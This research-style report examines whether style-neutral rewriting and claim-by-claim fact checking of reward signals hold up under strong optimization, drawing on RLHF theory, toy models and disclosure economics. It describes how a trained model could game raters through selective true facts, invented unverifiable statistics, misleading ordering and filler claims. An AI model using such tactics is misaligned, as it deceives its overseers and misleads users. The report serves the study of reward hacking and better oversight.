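# Whether style-neutral and claim-by-claim rating hold up under strong optimization

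## How style-neutral and claim-by-claim rating work

Style-neutral rating and claim-by-claim rating are two ways of scoring a language model's answers so that good presentation cannot raise the score. A style-neutral protocol strips an answer down to plain prose before a rater sees it, or corrects the score for features like length and formatting. A claim-by-claim protocol splits the answer into short factual claims, checks each one against outside evidence and calculates the score from the results. Developers want such methods because they train models on ratings, and raters (human or machine) tend to overrate confident, well-formatted answers.

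Answers can still mislead raters under either protocol. Even in plain prose, an answer can mention only the studies that favour a treatment, or include a convincing figure that nobody can look up. Whether a model strongly optimized against neutralized ratings learns to mislead raters this way depends first on how the ratings are used in training.

### From ratings to a trained model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). First, developers train a model to follow instructions. Second, they collect comparisons, in which a rater picks one of two answers to the same question, and use these choices to train a reward model that gives any answer a numerical score. Third, an algorithm samples answers from the first model, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the first model to make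 high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The score is a proxy reward, since it stands in for a quality that nobody can measure directly.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. The model is fitted to raters' choices without their reasons, so if raters pick answers with bullet points because they look thorough, the model learns to reward bullet points. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model trained on preference data with a formatting bias favoured answers in bold 89.0% of the time and answers in list form 92.5% of the time.

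People may be less swayed by formatting than language models are. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five language models and two human annotators pairs of answers with identical content, one formatted in markdown and one in plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, the humans chose the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only two annotators.

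It isn't, once training acts on it. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for where such training ends up if it runs to its optimum:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y in the starting model, π*(y) is its probability after training, and β is the strength of the penalty. A 57% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.28. With β at 0.1, the odds of the formatted version against the plain one grow about 17-fold. With β at 0.02, the value in one of Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, they grow more than a million-fold. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the policy, though these numbers are only an illustration because real runs stop well short of that optimum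 and reward models differ in scale.

Lambert calls the general problem over-optimization, in which the proxy score keeps rising while true quality improves at first and then declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model fails to generalize to new examples. An over-optimized policy scores better even on new questions, but the score is only an imperfect measure of quality.

### What stronger optimization pressure means

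Optimization pressure is how far training pushes the policy towards high-scoring answers. The usual measure is KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the new policy π, where π₀ is the policy before training. It is zero when training hasn't changed the policy.

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. One draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and about 10 for 60,000. To measure how pressure affects true quality, they used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller proxies on its choices, and then optimized against the proxies. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n followed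 d(a − b·d), where a and b depend on the proxy. This curve rises to a peak at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Reinforcement learning produced a curve of a different shape and used far more KL for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

More recent work puts a ceiling on what pressure can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove, for a simplified model in which the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, that the true gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

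σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL budget, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true quality, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K passes the logarithmic term, more pressure cannot raise the ceiling. The bound holds even if every comparison is correct. So raters whom style never fooled would still supply only a limited amount of guidance, and a developer who kept pushing past it would be raising the score without any assurance of raising the quality. (The theorem limits the gain. It leaves open what a policy does with the surplus pressure, and persuasion is only one candidate.)

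### One question, four answers

Suppose a patient asks whether a certain plant extract prevents migraine. The extract and its trials are invented here for illustration. Five randomized trials exist: three with more than 300 patients each found no difference from placebo, and two with 40 patients each found about two fewer migraine days a month. A model might give any of these answers:

- The formatted answer reports all five trials as bullet points under a bold headline, in a tone of complete assurance.
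- The neutral answer reports the same five trials in the same order, in four flat sentences.
- The one-sided answer reports the two small trials, accurately, and stops.
- The invented-statistic answer reports all five trials and then adds that at one regional headache clinic, 68% of patients who took the extract for three months had half as many migraine days. No such record exists.

A rater in a hurry might well prefer any of the other three to the neutral answer.

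### Taking the style out

The most direct way to normalize style is to have a language model rewrite each answer before anyone judges it. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives two sets of rewriting instructions. They were meant to hide whether a human or an AI wrote a peer review, but they would work for rating with little change. The milder set works sentence by sentence and bans the first person, emphatic adjectives and hedges such as "may", aiming for 12 to 25 words a sentence. The stricter set allows only declarative facts, with no recommendations or evaluative stance, in sentences of 12 to 18 words.

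Either set of rules would make the formatted answer nearly identical to the neutral one, so the two would score the same. The one-sided answer would pass through almost unchanged because it is already two declarative facts, and so would the clinic figure. The ban on hedges also does some damage, because it makes "may reduce migraine" and "reduces migraine" identical, so a policy gains nothing by being careful. Under the stricter rules, a medical answer would also lose its advice to see a doctor.

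Rewriters also make mistakes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used language models to change one attribute of an answer, such as its sentiment, and leave everything else alone, but the models also corrected typos and shifted tone or length. *RATE* therefore rewrites twice and compares one rewrite with another, so that accidental changes common to both cancel out. A protocol that rewrites both answers in a comparison already gets some of this benefit. But the accidental changes cancel only if they are unrelated to the attribute under study, which would not hold if a rewriter distorted cautious sentences more than bold ones.

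There is some evidence that restyling answers removes only part of a judge's bias. Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that restyling the answers cut one measure of this bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The remaining bias suggests that the content of the answers also contributed. However, the new style was "attractive" rather than neutral, so the result is only loosely comparable to style-neutral rating.

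Another approach corrects the score and leaves the answer unchanged. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, the operators estimate each model's strength with a Bradley–Terry regression. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added style variables to this regression, measuring the differences between the two answers in length and in numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. The regression then attributes part of each win to style and the rest to the model. They divided each length difference by the combined length, so 520 tokens (word fragments) against 500 counts as a gap of about 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Of the style variables, length had by far the largest effect.

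The style correction accounts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. When a later LMArena analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone, models with strong emotional appeal dropped in the ranking, including an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference". The corrections also do not carry over from one setting to another. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators went back to uncorrected scores for answers with web search after noticing that style had different effects there. Li and colleagues point out that longer answers may also have more substance, as when they include a worked explanation, in which case the regression lowers a model's score for being better.

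The training reward itself can also penalize style. Lamparth and colleagues subtract λ · (number of tokens)/100 from the reward model's score, with λ set to 4 or 8. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy became overconfident. They call this kind of failure bias substitution, meaning that when one bias is removed from the reward, training exploits another and the model is no better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) intervenes earlier, while the reward model is being trained, and weights each preference pair according to its measured effect on benchmark performance.

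With a statistical correction or a length penalty, the rater still sees the original answer. The formatted answer loses its credit for bullets and bold type, but it keeps any credit for its confident tone unless tone is one of the features corrected for. The one-sided answer does rather well under a length penalty, because leaving out three trials makes it shorter.

### Checking claim by claim

Claim decomposition splits an answer into statements and checks whether each one is true. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes a typical system. A language model reads the answer one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before and one after for context, and extracts the verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The model skips advice, opinion and fiction. Two earlier systems, FActScore and SAFE,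 extracted everything, including claims like "3.2 is a number".

Each claim is then used as a Google Search query, which returns up to ten results. A language model compares the claim with these results. The claim counts as supported if the results support every part of it, contradicted if they conflict with some part, and inconclusive otherwise. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims, of which 55% were labeled supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the researchers combined contradicted and inconclusive claims under a single "unsupported" label.

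That merger matters a good deal for the invented clinic figure, which a web search will neither confirm nor refute. If inconclusive claims count against an answer, the figure lowers the answer's rating. If the system drops them from the count, it doesn't. But counting them also penalizes the many honest claims that are inconclusive for mundane reasons, such as a search that failed to find the right page.

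The last step is to calculate the score. Factual precision is the number of supported claims divided by the number of extracted claims. Precision alone rewards saying very little, so Song and colleagues combine it with a form of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. K is the median number of claims in answers to questions of that type. The final score, F1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. For the migraine question, with one claim per trial, K at 5, and a checker that makes no errors, the answers score as follows.

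| Answer | What a rater of rewritten text sees | Supported claims | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatted | The same text as the neutral answer | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Neutral | Five trials, mostly negative | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-sided | Two trials, both positive | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| One-sided, plus three true facts about the plant | Two positive trials and some botany | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
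| Invented statistic | Five trials and an encouraging figure | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

The recall term lowers the one-sided answer's score only because the answer is short. Adding three facts about where the plant grows restores a perfect score, even though the answer is still one-sided. The penalty for the invented figure also shrinks as the answer gets longer. One invented claim alongside twenty supported ones lowers F1 only to 0.98.

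### What training can still exploit

N(y) is what remains of answer y after the neutralizing step, and r(N(y)) is the score the rater or checker gives it. Training raises this score. Two answers with the same N(y) always get the same score, so training creates no incentive to produce one rather than the other.

When the reward is r(N(y)), the formula for the trained optimum multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same neutral content by the same factor, so their odds relative to one another stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model used bullet points for a given content 30% of the time, the trained model does too. All of the KL divergence between the two models comes from changes in which neutral content the policy produces, and none of it comes from style if normalization works perfectly.

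Of course, that is what its designers want. Some of the pressure that went into bold type can now go into accuracy. But whatever N preserves remains open to exploitation, and exploitation will pay wherever r is wrong about plain content. A rater with all five trials on the desk would mark the one-sided answer down at once. A rater who knows only what the answer reports cannot. So a good deal hangs on what the rater knows, which rewriting does nothing to improve. (A language model doing the rewriting will also let some style through, and in this notation whatever gets through is simply part of what N preserves.)

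The content-level routes that remain open come to four.

*Selective truth* means stating only true things, chosen so that the reader draws a false conclusion, as the one-sided answer does. A faithful rewrite preserves it, and claim checking can't detect it because every claim is true.

An *unverifiable specific* is a concrete, plausible detail that the rater or checker can neither confirm nor refute with the means available, like the clinic's 68%. Rewriting also preserves this kind of detail, and may make it more convincing by removing words that would have made a reader suspicious. Under claim checking, its effect on the rating depends on how the method treats inconclusive claims.

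*Misleading order* means arranging true, even complete, information so that it leaves the wrong impression. An answer could describe the two small trials at length, then explain how the extract might work, and mention the three large trials only in its last sentence. Sentence-by-sentence rewriting keeps that order, and a claim score is the same whatever the order.

*Filler claims* are supported claims that don't help answer the question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found them in early experiments on training a model to be factually accurate, described in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model said that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

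Both protocols leave these routes open, but style-neutral rating can also reward a model for taking them. A person who rates a rewritten answer still gives an overall verdict, so a slanted selection earns more reward if it makes the answer more convincing. A pure claim score includes no verdict on persuasiveness, so it neither punishes nor encourages slanted selection and misleading order. It does encourage padding and a preference for claims that are easy to confirm. The difference between the protocols narrows if a developer adds a term for overall quality to the claim score, as Chen and colleagues do, with a language model as the judge, to keep answers relevant.

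### What would count as holding or failing

A fair test compares a policy trained under the protocol with one trained on raw ratings, using the same method and optimization pressure, and measures true quality separately from the score. For the migraine question, true quality could be how closely a reader's belief matches that of someone who has read all five trials.

A protocol holds if, as pressure rises, true quality keeps rising or levels off without falling, and the four routes become no more common than in the starting model's answers. It partly holds if the policy ends up better than the one trained on raw ratings but one or more of the routes become more common as pressure rises, or if true quality still peaks and declines but the peak comes later, which corresponds to a smaller b in Gao and colleagues' curve. It fails if the score climbs while true quality ends up no better than under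 raw ratings, because the persuasion has moved into the content.

A protocol can also lower true quality without driving the policy towards any new trick, by removing something useful, such as the hedges in a medical answer. Lamparth and colleagues call this overcorrection, and their classification of outcomes suggests treating it as a separate case. The fix is a gentler rewrite, whereas a policy that has learned to select its facts calls for a better-informed rater.

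The answers used to test a protocol have to come from the trained policy. One-sided answers may be rare in a fixed collection of older answers, so a protocol can look sound there only because no policy has yet been optimized against it. For the same reason, a study in which raters overlook slanted selections shows that a policy could exploit this weakness. Showing that the protocol fails requires a policy that exploits it more and more as training goes on.

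## What optimization theory predicts when one bias is removed

Once raters see only neutralized answers, training no longer rewards style. As a small calculation shows, the effect on persuasion through content then depends, in theory, on how the developer limits training and on whether style and persuasive content tend to occur together in the starting model's answers.

### A toy model

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose every answer has a style score s, a content-persuasion score p and a quality score q. Across the starting model's answers, these scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Style affects ratings most, so the reward is r = 3s + p + q.

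Training to the optimum multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where β is again the strength of the penalty. For style this gives

exp(−s²/2) · exp(3s/β) ∝ exp(−(s − 3/β)²/2)

which is the same bell curve moved up by 3/β. Persuasion and quality each move up by 1/β in the same way. Moving a bell curve of variance 1 by a distance m costs m²/2 in KL divergence, and the costs of independent features add up:

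KL = (9 + 1 + 1)/(2β²) = 11/(2β²)

A developer with a KL budget of 8 would set β to 0.83. Average style then rises by 3.62, and average persuasion and quality rise by 1.21 each. If the developer removes style from the reward, leaving p + q, the KL divergence falls to 1/β², so the same budget allows a β of 0.35. Persuasion and quality then rise by 2.83 each. The squared shifts always add up to twice the KL budget, here 16, and style accounted for 82% of that total before it was removed.

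If the developer instead removes style but leaves β at 0.83, the KL divergence falls from 8 to 1.45. Persuasion and quality stay at exactly 1.21, so no optimization shifts from style to content.

Both situations arise in practice. Best-of-n sampling has a fixed budget because its KL divergence depends only on n, not on the reward (a budget of 8 corresponds to about 8,100 answers). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some developers adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Others divide the rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this multiplies the effective penalty by that standard deviation. In the toy model, removing style cuts the standard deviation from √11 to √2, which lowers the effective penalty by just enough to restore the full budget, so a developer may have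 a fixed KL budget without having chosen one.

Extra pressure on content raises quality as much as persuasion, so it is not bad in itself. If each unit of persuasion did as much harm as k units of quality do good, the net gain would be 1.21(1 − k) with style in the reward and 2.83(1 − k) without it. Removing style thus multiplies the net effect of the content part of the ratings, good or bad, by about 2.3.

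### When style and persuasion go together

The assumption that style and persuasion are independent is convenient but probably false. In some models, the answers that sound like a sales pitch may also be the ones that pick out the favourable trials, which would make the correlation positive. In others, long answers full of bullet points may list all five migraine trials while short, plain ones mention two, which would make it negative.

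If style and persuasion have correlation ρ, rewarding style also shifts persuasion. Persuasion then shifts by (1 + 3ρ)/β with style in the reward and by 1/β without it. At a fixed penalty, removing style therefore changes persuasion by −3ρ/β, which is an increase if ρ is negative and a decrease if ρ is positive.

With a fixed budget the freed pressure comes on top. The KL divergence is (11 + 6ρ)/(2β²) before the removal and 1/β² after it, which gives these shifts in persuasion:

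| Correlation of style and persuasion | Budget fixed at 8: before → after | Penalty fixed at 0.83: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.71 → 2.83 | −0.60 → 1.21 |
| 0 | 1.21 → 2.83 | 1.21 → 1.21 |
| +0.5 | 2.67 → 2.83 | 3.02 → 1.21 |

A correlation of −0.5 is the worrying case. Training on raw ratings had made the answers less slanted than the starting model's because showier answers were also more complete, and neutralizing style removes that accidental protection. With a correlation of +0.5 and a fixed penalty, removing style cuts persuasion by 60%. With a fixed budget instead, the two effects nearly cancel, and persuasion falls only if the correlation exceeds about 0.56.

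The sign of the correlation in real models has to be measured. Lamparth and colleagues measured a related correlation in 14,375 responses by eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in every post used. Responses that sided with the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A reward that favours short answers should therefore make a model more sycophantic, but sycophancy did not change significantly when the researchers trained a model with a length penalty. Sycophancy is also related to selective truth but not the same thing, and the correlation for selective truth could be positive or negative.

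### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues generalize this reasoning. They take a list of measurable features, such as length and confidence, and fit a linear regression of the reward on all of them over a fixed set of test answers. They define the reward's reliance on a feature as that feature's coefficient. A single-feature mitigation is any change to the reward that brings one of these coefficients closer to zero. The standard version subtracts the coefficient times the feature from the reward, which leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

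Taking 3s out of the toy reward is a mitigation of exactly this standard kind. Style-neutral rewriting meets the general definition if it reduces the reward's reliance on style, but it need not leave the other coefficients alone. Raters who can't go by formatting any more may lean harder on a striking statistic. If their weight on persuasion went from 1 to 2, persuasion would double even at a fixed penalty. (Claim-by-claim rating replaces the whole reward, so it falls outside the definition.)

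Lamparth and colleagues classify a mitigation by comparing the policies trained to their optimum on the old and new rewards, at the same β. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any other spurious feature changed. A feature is spurious if true quality does not depend on it when the other features are held constant.

| True quality | No other spurious feature moves | Another spurious feature moves |
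|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In these definitions, "moves" covers falls as well as rises, so a mitigation that reduced a second bias along with the first would count as contaminated, or even as substitution if quality did not improve. The definition of "spurious" causes more trouble for content persuasion. If slanted selection of evidence leaves readers with false beliefs, true quality depends on it, so it isn't spurious. A policy that stopped using bold type and learned to leave out inconvenient trials could then be labeled "overcorrection". A developer can avoid this by adding the accuracy of readers' beliefs to the list of features. Slant then harms quality through a listed feature, so it counts as spurious again.

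Ordinary overcorrection happens either because the mitigation went too far or because the feature it removed carried real information, as hedges do. To find out which, Lamparth and colleagues propose removing the feature by degrees. If some partial removal gives better answers than no removal, the developer can use that amount. If none does, a gentler version of the same mitigation won't help, and the developer would have to separate the useful part of the feature from the rest, for instance by letting the rewriter keep hedges that reflect the evidence.

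### Why a fixed test set cannot tell success from substitution

The first of two theorems concerns evaluations on a fixed set of answers, which most reward model benchmarks use. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can reliably separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. This applies to ranking accuracy, win rates, style-controlled accuracy and any combination of them.

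The proof uses the same arithmetic as the toy model. The reward is the sum of three features: the one to be removed, a second spurious feature, and quality. In the test set all three are uncorrelated. In the starting model's answers, the feature to be removed has a correlation ρ with the second spurious feature and τ with quality. Removing it then shifts the second feature by −ρ/β and quality by −τ/β. Lamparth and colleagues choose four starting models:

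| ρ | τ | Outcome after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −½ | Successful mitigation |
| ½ | −½ | Contaminated success |
| ½ | slightly above 0 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | ½ | Overcorrection |

The test set, rewards and mitigation are the same in all four cases, so every score is the same too. In the substitution example, the second bias falls because ρ is positive. Setting ρ to −½ makes the second bias rise without changing the rest of the proof, so the theorem also covers what most people would mean by substitution.

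So even if raters of a large library of rewritten answers ignored formatting and chose the better answer more often than before, a developer would not know how a policy trained on their ratings would behave.

The theorem proves that misleading test sets exist but gives no estimate of how often real ones mislead. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, one can avoid this problem by weighting each answer by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would produce. This works poorly under strong optimization. At a KL divergence of 8, a typical answer from the trained policy is about 3,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model, so a modest test set may contain nothing like it.

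The scale of the reward also affects how far the policy moves. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but the policy trains as if β had doubled. Neutralizing the style of answers could easily shrink the scores in this way. If raters find plain answers harder to tell apart, their choices come closer to an even split, and a reward model fitted to those choices gives smaller differences in score. The policy then moves less at the same β. A style-neutral run could therefore look safer than a run on raw ratings only because its policy was optimized less strongly.

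### What measuring the trained policy can settle

The second theorem is more encouraging. Developers can always identify the right outcome if they measure true quality and every other spurious feature in the answers of both trained policies. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes, so the signs of their averages determine the cell of the table. The theorem is useful because it shows which measurements are enough. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short training run or best-of-n sampling against the new reward, with at least two different starting models, while tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

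That recommended list would miss most of the routes described in the previous section. An answer that reports only the two favourable trials out of five, or invents a clinic statistic, can have ordinary length and confidence and contain no flattery. Lamparth and colleagues accept this limit and say that passing such a test shows only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. To catch content persuasion, a developer would have to think beforehand to count omitted trials and uncheckable figures.

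The theorem also assumes a measure of true quality. If the evaluators of the final answers know no more than the raters whose ratings trained the policy, a slanted answer will fool both groups and the policy will seem to have improved.

Averages can also miss a slant that depends on the patient. A policy that favoured the extract when answering hopeful patients and disfavoured it when answering sceptical ones could show no average slant. In a finite sample no average is exactly zero, so the developer must decide how large a change counts. A developer who tests many features, each with its own margin of error, will eventually find an apparent substitution by chance.

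### What happens as pressure grows

In the toy model, quality rises with the square root of the KL budget, however large the budget gets. Gao and colleagues derived much the same result in 2022 for a proxy reward equal to true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy reward raises quality by a fixed fraction of a point, equal to quality's share of the proxy's variance. In the toy model, that share is one eleventh when style is included and one half when it is removed.

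Their experiments gave a different result. With best-of-n sampling, the true score rose and then fell along the curve described in the previous section. With reinforcement learning, it followed d(a − b·log d), where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. That curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger and smaller policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A stronger KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Since independent bell-curve noise cannot produce a decline, something in the errors must have favored worse responses.

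Harmful persuasion could play that part. Suppose a little slant does readers little harm but a lot does a great deal, so that an answer's true value is q − p²/4. The gain in true value over the starting model is then:

| KL budget | Style in the reward | Style removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 22 | 1.00 | −0.81 |

Without style, the gain follows d − d²/4, the same shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling. The gain peaks at 1.00 in both columns, but at a budget of 4 for the neutralized reward and 22 for the raw reward. Some of the optimization had gone harmlessly into style, so removing style makes light training more efficient and heavy training more dangerous. This result assumes harmless style, independence and a fixed budget, and the comparison would change if a confident tone misled readers. Still, it shows how a style-neutral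 protocol could do well in a short trial run and badly in a long one.

Gao and colleagues did not test this directly, because the large reward model that stood in for human raters also defined true quality. Any answer it overrated would have counted as good. The decline they measured arose because a smaller model imitated the rater imperfectly, whereas content persuasion exploits the rater's own errors. The same limitation applies to Aouad and colleagues, who used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater and found that the best achievable score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. More comparisons train the reward model to predict what raters prefer, including any preference they have for slanted answers.

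Some evidence suggests that correcting for one style feature doesn't stop the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and measures quality by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but it did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. The reason is unclear, and GPT-4 has its own biases.

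Content persuasion might also grow when style is not neutralized. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that models first exploit surface features such as length, then move on to deeper strategies, including fabricated reasoning and manipulation of the judge, as optimization pressure and ability increase. The toy model has no such sequence, because style and persuasion rise in the same proportion at every budget, but it also assumes that style can always be increased. Once an answer is as well formatted as it can be, further optimization has to raise ratings some other way. In that case, removing style from the ratings would only hasten a shift that strong enough training would cause anyway.

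### Rare answers with enormous scores

So far every feature has followed a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. Kwa and colleagues study rewards whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that some policy then earns an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is not also heavy-tailed, that policy's answers are on average no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

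The proof constructs a policy that matches the starting model except in a small fraction c/t of cases, when it gives an answer scoring above t. These cases add at least about c to the average reward. They add at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(t)) to the KL divergence from the starting model, where P(t) is the chance that one of the starting model's answers scores above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t, so for a fixed c the divergence approaches zero as t increases. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1 in t³. A policy that gives an answer scoring above 10,000 once in every thousand responses raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. With a bell curve, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000.

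By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors have light tails and are independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality has no upper bound. This result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, raters make no errors about very good or very bad answers and large but unbiased errors about middling ones. Choosing only answers that score above a high threshold then yields middling answers whose errors raised their scores, however high the threshold is.

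The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, seemed to have light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This search cannot rule out rarer answers with far higher scores. But if the tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues saw probably came from errors that depend on quality, which is also how Kwa and colleagues explain it.

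The largest total errors will come from whichever part of the rating, style or content, has the heavier tail. Neutralizing style therefore removes the worst danger if style has the heavier tail, but not if content does. For example, an answer's content might win over nearly every rater by citing a fabricated trial of 9,000 patients that seems to settle the migraine question. The starting model might almost never produce such an answer, and a faithful rewrite would leave it just as convincing.

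A claim-by-claim score cannot grow without limit like this, because it never exceeds 1. But the cap does not prevent scoring errors within that limit. The one-sided answer padded with botany gets the same score as the complete one, so optimizing that score, however strongly, would not make training favor the complete answer.

Under style-neutral rating with an unbounded reward model, a heavy-tailed error would also be hard to notice. The KL divergence would stay close to zero, and if the policy exploited the error in only one of every thousand responses, a reviewer who read a hundred responses would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

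## What theory says about persuading with selected true facts

In the toy model of the previous section, raters gave slanted answers higher scores. Whether real raters do so depends on what they conclude from the facts an answer leaves out. Economists studied the same question about salesmen in the early 1980s, and their first results were reassuring. If the listener is suspicious enough, a speaker who can withhold the truth but cannot lie gains nothing by withholding it.

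### Why silence can count as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples in closed boxes. Customers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may make any true statement about the contents, or none. A customer who hears "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, customers should conclude that a box is empty if the seller says nothing about it. Since customers assume the lowest number the statement allows, the seller does best to give the exact number.

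In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has N pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each one, but not falsify it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer understands how the salesman chooses his reports, the buyer ends up with the same estimate of quality as if the salesman had concealed nothing. Economists call this unravelling. The salesman could always report everything, so whatever he reports instead must lead the buyer to an estimate at least as high as the full data would. But a buyer who understands how the salesman chooses cannot overestimate quality on average. Since the estimates are never too low and are right on average, they can't be too high either.

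### Ten studies, three of them reported

Suppose there are ten studies of a drug. Each comes out favourable with probability 0.5 if the drug is useless and 0.8 if it works, and a rater initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. A model has access to all ten results and always reports three favourable ones if there are at least three.

A naive rater treats the three studies as the only ones, or as a random sample. Each favourable result multiplies the odds that the drug works by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so three of them give odds of 1.6³, or about 4.1 to 1. A sceptical rater asks how likely such a model is to find three favourable studies among ten. The chance is 94.5% if the drug is useless and more than 99.9% if it works, which gives odds of about 1.06 to 1. A claim checker would find every claim in the answer supported. But a useless drug typically has five favourable studies out of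 ten, and anyone who saw all ten results would put the odds at about 9 to 1 against it.

Scepticism has stopped the rater from being too optimistic, but the rater still knows almost nothing about the drug. Unravelling would do much better. It needs one more option, namely that the model can report all ten results and the rater can confirm that the list is complete. A model whose rating rises with the rater's belief then does better by full disclosure whenever the full results look better than silence about the other seven:

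| Favourable results among models that report only three | Rater's belief that the drug works | Who would do better by reporting all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | 51% | Models with 7 (belief 63%) or more |
| 3 to 6 | 14% | Models with 6 (30%) |
| 3 to 5 | 5% | Models with 5 (10%) |
| 3 or 4 | 1.9% | Models with 4 (2.6%) |
| 3 | 0.7% | Nobody is left to gain |

Every time the models with the best remaining results switch to full disclosure, reporting only three looks worse, which pushes the next group to switch. (The steps are a way of finding the equilibrium. Training might get there by a different path, or not at all.)

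A limit on length blocks this process. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the N pieces of data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favourable. The buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst item reported. When all three reported studies are favourable, that assumption rules nothing out, so the odds stay at 1.06 to 1. If there were room for seven studies and all seven were favourable, the same sceptical rater would learn more, because at least seven favourable results out of ten are about 5.1 times as likely if the drug works as if it is useless. Length penalties therefore make it harder for a rater to infer what was left out.

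### The conditions that raters lack

Grossman's result requires that disclosure costs almost nothing, that buyers can check statements afterwards, and that they know what the seller has information about. Milgrom makes the last condition explicit by assuming, in effect, that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Claim-by-claim checking comes close to meeting the truthfulness condition. Style-neutral rating doesn't enforce it, though Grossman's reasoning suggests how raters should treat a detail they can't check. Sellers could guarantee any statement that is easy to verify, so buyers should treat a statement without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. A rater who followed this rule would give no credit for the invented clinic's 68% figure.

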